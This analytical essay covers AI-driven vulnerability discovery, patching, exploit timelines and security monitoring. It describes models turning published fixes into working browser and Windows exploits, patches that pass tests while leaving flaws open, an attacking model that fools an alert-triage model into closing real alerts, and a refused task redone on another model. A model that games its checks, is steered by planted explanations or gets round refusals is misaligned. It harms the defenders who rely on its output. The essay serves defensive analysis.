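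Companies report fast results when they use AI to patch their own code. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch in 2026. It says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing code they control, while an outsider who finds a bug in an open-source project has to go through its volunteers. OpenAI's playbook says that agents at the financial company Ramp found, checked and patched about 100 issues in six days while people reviewed the changes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the share of patches that later needed correction.

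Stenberg's experience with the OSS Scanner patches was less encouraging. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the batch arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems were still open. The change proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel is the largest case so far. Its system wrote a patch for each of the 948 privilege-escalation bugs, and the cost of about $1,280 per bug already includes the patch. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* gives the state of the fixes at the end of the study:

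| State of the fix | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the main kernel | 61 | 6% |
| Pending | 43 | 5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 32% |
| None of these | 545 | 57% |

These counts include fixes by other people. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, the most serious first, and was releasing the rest gradually as it reviewed them. It published the results on November 4, about three weeks after the run, so it isn't surprising that few fixes had been merged.

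The kernel's maintainers have become much faster at fixing bugs. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that a typical release used to fix about 500 vulnerabilities with CVE records. Linux 7.0 fixed about 1,000, and version 7.2 more than 1,500. At that rate, fixing OpenAI's 948 bugs would take about two-thirds of one release cycle if nobody else reported any. But most of the vulnerabilities counted were minor or affected obsolete drivers, so they may have taken less work than OpenAI's. The maintainers also removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone technology, which eliminated dozens of known vulnerabilities without having to patch each one.

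### Patches that pass their tests and leave the flaw open

BountyBench accepts a patch if a prepared attack fails on the patched program and tests of the program's normal functions pass. Most automated patching uses some version of this check.

One of BountyBench's examples is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Any logged-in user could delete another user's project, because the line of code that deletes a project checked only the project's number. A successful patch made that line also check that the project belonged to the user's organisation.

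A worse patch could pass the same check by blocking only the particular request that the prepared attack sends. The attack would fail and the normal functions would work, but a slightly different request would still reach the faulty line. Even the correct patch covers only deletion. If the code for renaming a project lacked the same permission check, users could still rename one another's projects.

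A patch can also hide the evidence of a bug. If a program crashes after writing outside its allotted memory, an agent might stop the crash but leave the bad write. The test then passes because it only checks for a crash.

An agent that sees the reproducer before writing the patch may fit the patch too closely to that one example. A defender can reduce this risk by holding back some tests. One agent writes the patch from the first reproducer. Another, which has not seen the first agent's reasoning, tries to reach the same flaw in other ways. The defender should also search the rest of the code for the same mistake and rerun the check on the installed version. OpenAI's playbook warns that teams often treat a merged patch as the end of the job.

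Extra compute helps with these checks. If one attempt has a 30% chance of exposing a bad patch, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance. The checks also matter more against an attacker with more compute, because anyone can learn where to look from a published fix. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches them for omissions and similar mistakes. Attackers can do the same, and one with ten times the defender's compute can make ten times as many attempts.

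A change that passes these checks still needs approval from a maintainer, who has to decide whether it suits the rest of the program and will have to look after it for years. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents have written, in which case the maintainer is the first person to review the code properly.

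### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Suppose four engineers spend a total of 160 hours a week on vulnerabilities, and each valid report takes four hours of human work from first reading to approved patch. They can fix 40 bugs a week. If 60 valid reports arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. If the engineers take reports in order of arrival, a new one will then wait 26 weeks.

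If better tools halve the human work to two hours per bug, the same engineers can fix 80 bugs a week and clear the backlog in another year. But a better model may then find ten times as many bugs. With 600 reports and 80 fixes a week, the backlog would pass 1,000 within two weeks. To keep up, the engineers could spend only 16 minutes on each report.

The engineers can fix the serious bugs first. If one report in ten is serious, 60 of the 600 are, and they have time to fix 80. But they have to identify those 60, and at half an hour per report, sorting all 600 takes 300 hours, nearly twice the time they have for all their work.

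Agents can do the sorting cheaply. The earlier budget for a mid-sized project allowed about $4.60 to rank each bug, or less than $3,000 a week for 600 reports. But the models are worst at judging severity. About 38% of the Glasswing findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical turned out to be less serious or not real. Engineers can tolerate those errors, since checking the findings only takes time. Ranking a serious bug too low is more dangerous, because the bug could go unpatched for months. Anthropic's totals do not show how often that happens.

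Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat open vulnerabilities as a queue. If N(t) is the number open at time t, V(t) the number that arrive, and P(t) and X(t) the numbers that defenders patch and attackers exploit, then

N(t + 1) = N(t) + V(t) − P(t) − X(t)

and the number never falls below zero. (They count a bug as leaving the queue when an attacker first exploits it, which is a simplification.) Defenders and attackers race for each bug, and a long queue slows the defenders because they have to divide a fixed capacity among more bugs. As in the earlier model of multiplying exploits, equal gains from AI on both sides can leave defenders worse off.

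Yun and colleagues also studied more than 4,000 bugs that Google's fuzzing service had found in open-source software. Most of the backlog comes from a minority of bugs that take extremely long to patch, so it persists after a burst of reports has passed. In a simulation on this data, varying the patching effort over time cut the average number of open bugs by more than 90% without increasing the total effort. Real projects would probably gain less, since volunteers can't shift their hours from quiet months to busy ones.

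The published counts for Anthropic's reports resemble the example. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of bugs reported to maintainers grew by about 150 a week and the number patched by about 23. Reported bugs without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. These are spread over 680 projects, an average of fewer than seven each. The load on any one project depends on how unevenly the bugs are distributed and on who else is sending reports.

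### More compute without more reviewers

A defender's output of fixes depends on whichever runs out first, compute or people. If C is the weekly spending on compute, c the compute cost of preparing one fix, H the hours that reviewers have and h the hours they need per fix, then

fixes per week = min(C / c, H / h)

Suppose a defender can spend $1,000 a week on compute, each fix costs $10 to prepare, and reviewers can handle 40 fixes a week. The defender can prepare 100 fixes but complete only 40. Doubling the compute raises the number prepared to 200, and the reviewers still complete 40. An attacker doesn't have this limit, because an exploit doesn't need a maintainer's approval or have to keep the rest of the program working.

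The earlier example with evenly spread difficulty shows what this does to security. The defender's search finds 50 bugs, and an attacker with ten times the compute finds about 73, including nearly all of those 50. How many of the 73 remain usable depends on how many the defender fixes:

| Defender | Finds | Fixes | Bugs the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of reviewers | 50 | 20 | about 53 |
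| Twice the compute, same reviewers | 57 | 20 | about 53 |
| Same compute, enough reviewers | 50 | 50 | about 24 |

Doubling the compute halves r but doesn't weaken the attacker, because the defender fixes no more bugs than before. A longer search might still help if it found serious bugs to fix instead of minor ones, or if the defender could switch off a faulty feature while waiting for a patch.

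Preparing bug reports can cost very little compared with reviewing them. Stenberg quotes Contrast Security, a security company that sells an alternative to AI scans, on one such scan of a program with 1.8 million lines. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone had fixed anything. A defender could use agents to discard many of the findings first, but even if they removed nine-tenths, reviewing the rest would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

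Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, also says that language models have made bugs much easier to find and report, but that patching has not become easier or faster at the same rate.

A defender short of reviewers should therefore use compute to reduce h, the human time per fix. Agents can merge duplicate reports, attack their own patches and cut each report down to what the maintainer needs. Stenberg complains that AI reports are always too long, even for simple bugs, so shorter reports alone would save time.

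Defenders can also pay for more reviewers, and for large searches this need not be the biggest expense. If each took four hours, OpenAI's 948 Linux patches would take about 3,800 hours to review, or roughly two years of one engineer's time. Even at $150 an hour, that would cost $570,000, less than half the cost of the search. It is harder to find reviewers who know the relevant part of the kernel and whose judgment the other maintainers trust. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one way to provide them. Engineers from OpenAI's programme with the security company Trail of Bits review AI findings before the maintainers see them and help write the patches.

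## Getting fixes to users before they become exploits

A fix protects users only once it is running on their machines, and until then it can lead attackers to the flaw. In the earlier example of a program that uses the size listed in an image file without checking it, the fix adds a line that checks the size. Anyone who compares the old and new code can see that line and work out what the program did without it. Programmers call this patch diffing. When the source code is secret, attackers can still compare the old program with the updated one, though that is much harder.

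Patch diffing, which compares code before and after a fix, spares an attacker most of the search for the bug. OpenAI's agents had 2.8 million lines of Linux to read, while an attacker who has the fix may need to read only a few dozen. Anyone who can run the shared model has enough compute for that, so the outcome depends less on the compute ratio than on whether the exploit or the update is ready first.

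Defenders used to have weeks to patch a vulnerability before attackers exploited it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that in 2017 the WannaCry malware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit.

### Epoch AI's attack on six Firefox releases

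Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts security fixes into its public source code before shipping them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI reported on whether the open-weight GLM-5.3 could identify these fixes and attack the version people were still using.

The researchers set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money. They gave the model a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they told the model to look for fixes missing from the current release, and that it then worked without help and chose which flaws to use. The goal was a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox and send the file to the attacker, without the visitor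 clicking on anything.

GLM-5.3 managed this against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took about 12. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. In one attempt, the model used a memory bug from an upcoming fix, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added more stages until the page worked.

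Attacks on the most recent versions needed more than the published fixes. They also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered on its own in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect that fix to make similar attacks harder.

They spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much attacking Chrome and failed, but they do not consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe. No provider's safeguards stopped them, although they had described the task to the model as a security exercise.

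### What the results mean for poor and rich attackers

The exploit costs $1,000, which a petty criminal can afford. Spending more would not buy a much better result, because the cheap attacks already worked on every version. A rich attacker might cut the wait from nearly 48 hours to about 12 by running a dozen copies and using the first to finish.

The preparation favours richer attackers because few poor ones have $100,000, though much of that sum probably paid for research that an attacker could skip. An attacker with a working set-up can reuse it on later releases, so $100,000 spread over a year of weekly releases adds about $1,900 to the price of each exploit. If somebody publishes or sells such a set-up, poorer attackers avoid most of the cost.

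Extra compute helps most with the unpublished flaw. An attacker with plenty of compute can search for such flaws in advance, stockpile them and combine them with the flaw that each new fix reveals. An attacker with little compute needs the model to find one during the same 48 hours. But a defender with the same model would probably also have found a flaw that GLM-5.3 found in every attempt. Fixing it earlier would have stopped these attacks on the recent versions, at least until an attacker found another flaw to replace it.

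The failure against Chrome would deter an attacker who cannot risk spending $100,000 for nothing, but it is less reassuring about a rich one. Even if the whole sum had paid for 100 independent attempts at $1,000 each, 100 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 3%. At that rate, each success would cost about $33,000, which a government could pay every week. Ament and colleagues also thought that Kimi K3.1 Pro might do better than GLM-5.3, but Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking ability before releasing the weights.

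### Anthropic's study of published patches

In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic had tested closed models on n-days, with the safeguards switched off. They used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 for the Windows kernel. For each patch, a model first had to write a program that triggered the flaw and crashed the unpatched software, and then turn the crash into a working exploit. Each model had three attempts at each stage. The two best models achieved:

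| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla released the patched Firefox 148 more than two weeks after the fix for the first exploited bug became public. Across all 18 patches, the median gap between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days.

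The Firefox test was easier than Epoch AI's. The models received the relevant fix and its severity rating, so they did not have to pick the fix out from other changes, and they attacked the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's protections. However, they had only three million tokens per attempt at each stage.

Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at crashing Firefox through each of the 18 flaws, and for seven flaws it succeeded every time. An attacker with more compute gains nothing from extra attempts on those seven, but they may help on the other 11.

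Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview produced eight Windows exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Keeping the source code secret therefore did not protect Windows from patch diffing, at least by the best closed model of the time. Epoch AI has not tested whether an open-weight model can do the same.

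Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of the 14, and it built a full exploit for one of those rated unlikely. A company that postpones patches for low-rated flaws relies on a judgment about what human attackers can do.

In June, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found nearly as good at building exploits. Defenders had less than three months between Anthropic's warning and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

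### A rumour of a bug

Some attackers may not need the fix. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. He said that within about ten minutes after a security patch went up for public discussion, his website was receiving requests that probed for the same kind of flaw. He took this as a sign that automated systems monitor public code.

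Scanners send such requests to websites all the time, so the timing may be partly a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's test is better evidence, because AI agents found the flaw when he gave them only a rough idea of what it was about. He used the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro because Claude Fable, a closed model, had refused the task. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the public patch.

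The earlier budget for a mid-sized project covered three attempts on each of 180 suspicious areas, which gave a 10% chance of finding a bug that one attempt in 30 would find. If a rumour narrows the search to five areas, the same budget covers 108 attempts on each, and the chance rises to 97%. Without the rumour, a 97% chance of finding that bug would take 36 times the compute.

An attacker with little compute who hears a rumour of a vulnerability can therefore do better than one with far more compute who has heard nothing. A vague public warning, or a conversation in a chat channel that outsiders can read, may prompt attackers to start looking for the flaw before any fix exists.

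### Counting the exposed days

Suppose an attacker needs T days to build an exploit after a fix becomes public, and the update reaches users after G days. The attacker can then use the exploit for

exposed days = max(0, G − T)

If the exploit is ready on day 2 and the update arrives on day 7, users have five exposed days. Other values give:

| Update arrives | Exploit after 2 days | Exploit after 1 day | Exploit after 12 hours |
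|---|---|---|---|
| Day 19 | 17 | 18 | 18.5 |
| Day 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Day 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the attacker's speed adds one exposed day to the original five, and even an instant exploit would add only two. Daily releases remove all five exposed days, or leave half a day if the attacker needs only 12 hours. More compute can help the attacker shorten T, but T is already small. The defender can gain far more by shortening G, which depends on testing, release schedules and restarts.

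The formula covers one fix at a time, but a large project publishes new ones constantly. If one exploitable fix becomes public each week and attackers need two days to turn each into an exploit, they have an average of 2.4 usable exploits at any moment when updates take 19 days to reach users, and 0.7 when updates take seven. With five such fixes a week, they have 3.6 even when updates take seven days. A defender who uses AI to find and fix more bugs therefore also gives attackers more bugs to exploit until the updates arrive.

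### Keeping fixes private until release

A project can shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users being able to install it by keeping the fix out of its public code until the update is ready. Ament and colleagues recommend this where possible. They also advise against patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

Open-source projects depend on public testing, which they lose when fixes are submitted privately. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that several groups of Linux developers run automatic tests on fixes posted to the public mailing lists, and that an automated reviewer called Sashiko reads them too. A privately submitted fix skips these checks and ends up on the lists anyway. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* warns that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, since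 it may overlook legitimate uses of the code. If the fix is incomplete, users have to wait for another one, and attackers know where to look.

Secrecy about a fix also ends on release day, when anyone can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. It stops attackers from learning about the flaw from the fix before release, but it doesn't help users who install the update late.

Some projects compromise by publishing the fix without saying what it is for. Mozilla describes its fixes blandly, but GLM-5.3 still recognised security fixes for all six versions. Linux developers likewise leave the method of attack out of the note that accompanies a fix. An attacker then has to work out the method, but this now takes little effort with a capable model.

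### Releasing more often

Mozilla now releases Firefox's small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Google now updates Chrome every week. But weekly releases were not enough to protect Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions tested, which had come out within 40 days.

Even with weekly releases, a fix can take more than a week to reach users because it may first spend time in test versions. If a fix becomes public today but goes into a release three weeks from now, users wait three weeks, even if other releases come out in between. Ament and colleagues therefore suggest moving fixes from test versions to the main release faster.

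Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has a similar delay. Its kernel updates used to follow a regular four-week cycle, with overlapping two-week cycles for serious security fixes, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* announces a single two-week cycle instead. The new cycles overlap, so a kernel comes out every week, according to Linuxiac's *Ubuntu Kernels Move to Weekly Releases for Faster CVE Fixes* (2026). If each cycle accepts fixes only at its start, a fix still takes two to three weeks to come out. If an exploit were ready on day 2, users would then be exposed for 12 to 19 days.

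Faster releases leave less time for testing, and every kernel update normally requires a restart. Canonical lets customers choose how much of that risk to take. *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a faster, uncertified release option for teams that cannot wait. A bank might use it for internet-facing servers and keep certified kernels elsewhere.

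A workaround can protect users before the patch is ready. Canonical aims to make machines safer within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). In spring 2026, its Ubuntu security team shipped a small package that switched off the kernel module containing Copy Fail, a flaw that lets a user gain privileges they should not have, while the patched kernels were still in preparation. In the timeline above, a workaround on day 2 would arrive just as the exploit was ready. But users lose whatever the disabled module did, and Canonical says some flaws will have no safe workaround.

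### Shortening or dropping embargoes

The Linux kernel treats bugs found with AI as already public, so they get no embargo. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that Tarreau wrote the rule and that it arrived with Linux 7.1. The stated reason is that several researchers find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day", which fits the duplicate reports described earlier. If an attacker has also found the bug, an embargo only delays the fix.

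Under the rule, the reporter posts the fix to the public lists but sends the reproducer privately to the maintainers, so attackers at least have to write their own. For bugs found without AI, the developers may delay a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to give others time to test it and coordinate a large rollout.

The case for an embargo is that publishing a fix reveals the flaw to every attacker, while before that only the few who had found it could use it. Suppose an embargo lasts seven days and users get the update on day 8. Without the embargo, the fix is public at once, but users don't get the update until day 4 because nobody has prepared the rollout.

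| | With embargo | Without embargo |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker already has an exploit | 8 exposed days | 4 exposed days |
| Attackers learn of the flaw from the fix and need 2 days | 0 exposed days | 2 exposed days |

If q is the probability that an attacker already has an exploit, the expected number of exposed days is 8q with the embargo and 4q + 2(1 − q) without it. The two are equal when q is one third, and dropping the embargo is better when q is higher.

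The real threshold is probably higher, because the calculation treats a day with one attacker the same as a day with thousands. But q is also higher when attackers and defenders use the same model, and higher still when the attacker has more compute, so the kernel's rule makes sense for bugs that a common model finds easily. A short embargo still seems worthwhile for a bug that took an unusual method or a lot of compute to find. The kernel's rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, perhaps because a reporter can hardly know how many others would find the same bug.

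### Updating automatically

Releasing a fix on day 1 achieves little if users install it on day 30. Firefox downloads updates in the background, so users only have to restart the browser. Companies often install updates more slowly. Xiao and colleagues used Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, as a relatively fast example. A patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and devices must restart on day 11. If an exploit is ready on day 2, a computer that waits for the forced restart is exposed for nine days.

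Companies stagger updates to catch faulty ones before they reach every machine. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. An attacker who took over an automatic update system could also reach all of its users at once. These risks are a reason to test an update on a few machines first, but the test may have to take hours instead of a week. A company might update browsers and internet-facing servers first, and test longer before updating machines that outsiders cannot easily reach.

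Automatic updates also avoid the wait for someone to decide that an update matters. Willison quotes a comment by Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, saying that GitHub used to assign CVE records to rclone's vulnerabilities within two or three days. By August 2026 it took three to four weeks, so rclone was releasing fixes before their records existed. A company that waits for a CVE record before installing an update would add most of a month to its patch gap.

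Lambert cites a report that cyber responders, who install urgent fixes by hand, also struggled to keep up in October 2026 after a wave of critical disclosures that included PHP2Shell.

### Devices that rarely or never get updates

On some devices the patch gap lasts for months or never closes. Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI is especially worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. Xiao and colleagues add industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Their owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance period or for new firmware from the manufacturer. Some owners have also promised customers that the equipment will run without interruption.

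If a factory installs updates every 90 days, an exploit ready on day 2 can leave it exposed for 88 days. An attacker who needs a month to build the exploit still has 60 days to use it. Extra compute matters least against such targets, because even a slow attacker with little compute has plenty of time.

Device makers often build their products on open-source components, which makes the problem worse. When a component's maintainers publish a fix, they also reveal the flaw in every router or camera that still contains the old version. The manufacturer may take months to pass the fix on, or may no longer exist.

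Owners can switch off the vulnerable feature, disconnect the device from the internet, or put a filter in front of it that blocks requests resembling the attack. Security engineers call such a filter a virtual patch, and a reader's comment on Schneier's post lists it among Madhavapeddy's proposals. It can be running within hours and requires no change to the device. But an attacker may get past it with a slightly different request, and somebody has to maintain it for as long as the device is in use.

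Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of bugs than rely on patching them faster. They suggest rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. Manufacturers can build both into new devices, but most old devices will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

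## Monitoring networks and responding to intrusions

A defender with unpatchable devices has to expect that an attacker will sometimes get in. The damage then depends on how quickly the defender notices and responds. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes AI agents for checking security alerts, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. An AI attacker can be much faster. The fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network took just over five hours, though no security team was defending it.

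### From the first log to a rebuilt machine

Suppose an intruder has stolen an employee's password. The security operations centre, the team that watches the company's network, has to take several steps, and an AI model can help with each.

| Step | What the defender does | How a model can help |
|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | Record logins, programs started and files opened | Find systems that record too little |
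| Raise alerts | Notice that the employee has never used this device before | Suggest new detection rules |
| Investigate | Find out what else the account has touched | Search the logs and piece together a timeline |
| Cut off access | Disable the account and isolate affected machines | List the accounts and passwords at risk |
| Rebuild | Reinstall machines from clean copies and replace passwords | Check that the new machines no longer have the old flaw |

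A model could also cut off access by itself, which would save time against a fast attacker. But if the alert is false, the model would lock out an employee or stop a service that customers need.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

False alerts are common because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detection software catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day this gives

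10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

About one alarm in a thousand is real. Catching every malicious event would add one true alarm every ten days, whereas lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms a day.

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of such work by assuming that a minor alert takes two minutes to triage and a junior analyst costs about $59 an hour. At those rates, triaging 10,000 alerts in a day would take 42 analysts working eight-hour shifts and cost about $20,000. The two-minute figure comes from the researchers' own experience because there is no standard measurement.

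A model can check the alerts for far less. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company network based on what Google has published about its own. The model read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it, and closed the ones it judged harmless. Each check cost between $0.0008 and $0.009, so 10,000 checks would cost between $8 and $90.

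The check removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier software had detected. If each malicious event in the example is a separate attack, analysts would receive about 1,000 false alarms and six or seven true ones. Four analysts could triage these alarms, but three or four attacks a day would go unnoticed.

A defender should therefore judge such a check by the attacks it misses as well as the work it saves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a system that dismisses every alert leaves analysts with no alerts to review but misses every attack.

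Running the same check twice may not help. When Canale repeated one run with the model's randomness set to zero, the model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Letting a small model investigate with tools raised the share of all attacks that analysts saw from 30% to 47%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day and took 1.8 times as many model calls.

### Limiting what the model may dismiss

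Canale got better results by combining weak signals into alerts before the model saw them. A strange login and an unusual download may each mean little, but they are more suspicious if they involve the same person. In the simulation, about 420,000 events a day produced 4,732 weak signals, which the software merged into 85 alerts.

The best system also sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. The model could close the others only when it was highly confident. Over three simulated periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. The model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the other 25 detected attacks.

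The model closed many alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. If a model wrongly closes 40% of real alerts, an attack that raises one alert has a 40% chance of being missed. With three independent alerts, the chance is about 6%.

The model lost four attacks in three new simulations. The whole system detected 88% of the kinds of attack that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other kinds. The simulated network recorded everything and had accurate lists of people and devices, so a real company would probably do worse. On one set of real login records, Canale's systems found the attackers only once while staying within the limit on false alarms.

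An attacker who shares the defender's model can also use it to practice getting alerts closed. Canale had an attacking model add innocent explanations to the information it controlled, see whether the checking model closed the alert, and try again. Within eight tries, the attacking model fooled a small checking model into closing 56% of the cases it would otherwise have kept open. Against the stronger Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases on the first try, and three more tries did not raise that figure.

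An attacker who has the defender's open-weight model can test these explanations on it privately, and one with more compute can test more of them. The attacker would still have to guess what instructions the defender gives the model and what other evidence it sees. Defenders can limit the damage by sending serious alerts to analysts regardless of the explanation.

### Whether monitoring needs compute to match the attacker's

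The cost of monitoring depends mostly on the defender's own activity. If E is the number of events a day, A the number of alerts that a model checks, and cₑ and cₐ the cost of processing each, then

daily compute cost = E · cₑ + A · cₐ

Canale's detection software cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so processing 10 million events a day would cost under a cent a day. The attacker's activity on private machines doesn't add to E or A.

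Attempts on the defender's network do add to it, but not by much. Suppose an intruder makes 4,000 attempts a day, the software raises an alert for 99% of them, and each check costs $0.009:

| Attempts a day | Events | Alerts | Cost of checking alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10,000 | $90 |
| 4,000 | 10.004 million | 14,000 | $126 |
| 40,000 | 10.04 million | 49,600 | $446 |

If attackers make ten times as many attempts, the defender spends about $320 more a day on compute, or less if it merges alerts from the same intruder. Most companies can afford that. But the 40,000 extra alerts would overwhelm the analysts if the software passed them on one by one.

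Attackers who make more attempts are also easier to notice. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, an intruder who makes 1,000 attempts stays hidden 37% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of staying hidden is less than 1 in 20,000. Extra compute helps an intruder more if it goes into planning a few quiet steps than if it goes into making more attempts.

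As a defender grows, it needs the capacity to investigate more alerts. Canale made the simulated company ten times larger but still allowed only ten false alarms a day. The cost per event did not change, but one of the better systems found only 32% of attacks, down from 62%, because each attack had to be picked out from ten times as much ordinary activity.

The one compute problem small defenders have is that their own hardware would sit idle. Canale put the cost of reserving a chip for a small local model for two days at about $190, compared with about $2 for calls to Gemini 4. At those prices, the chip is cheaper only above roughly 7,700 checks a day. Casoria and colleagues cite a median of about 100 alerts a day per organisation, and also find that self-hosting costs more than it saves at typical volumes.

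Analysts also have to redo the model's mistakes. Casoria and colleagues assume that a correct answer takes a fraction η of the usual time, and that a wrong one takes all of it plus a penalty β. With accuracy a, the time needed is

a · η + (1 − a)(1 + β)

times what it was before. If η is 0.7 and β is 0.2, a model that is right 80% of the time saves a fifth of the work, and one that is right half the time saves only a twentieth. In their simulations, most ways of adopting a model lost money, and accuracy mattered more than the price of the model.

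### Whether investigations improve with more compute

Once an alert proves real, the defender has to find out what happened. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested whether extra compute helps with this investigation as much as with hacking. They gave models 39 hacking challenges from a benchmark called Cybench and 31 questions from BOTS v1, a training exercise in which investigators search a company's logs after a website defacement and a ransomware attack. Each model attempted every task three times.

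Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80, counting every attempt that cost more as a failure.

| Model | Hacking, $0.80 limit | Hacking, full limit | Investigation, $0.80 limit | Investigation, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
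| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

The investigation scores are shares of the exercise's points. Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash gained much more on hacking. In a separate run, Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit for investigation to $4.20, but it scored only 73.9%.

They explain that extra money lets a hacking agent recover from false starts, but an investigating agent that has missed the important record often just runs more searches. Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls and got the highest investigation score. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls and scored about 21 points lower.

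The difference between hacking and investigating is less clear than this suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation than on hacking, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on a score of 91.3%. Opus 4.8 gained 42% of the points it was still missing on hacking and 30% of those it was missing on investigation, while GPT-5.5 gained a little under a third on both. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash differed sharply between the two tasks, and 14 of its 93 attempts at the higher limit ran into a separate cap on messages.

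Some models also seem to have memorized answers to the exercise, which dates from 2017. Opus 4.8 scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 55% without access to the logs. Extra compute doesn't help with answers a model has already memorized, so it might help more in a new investigation.

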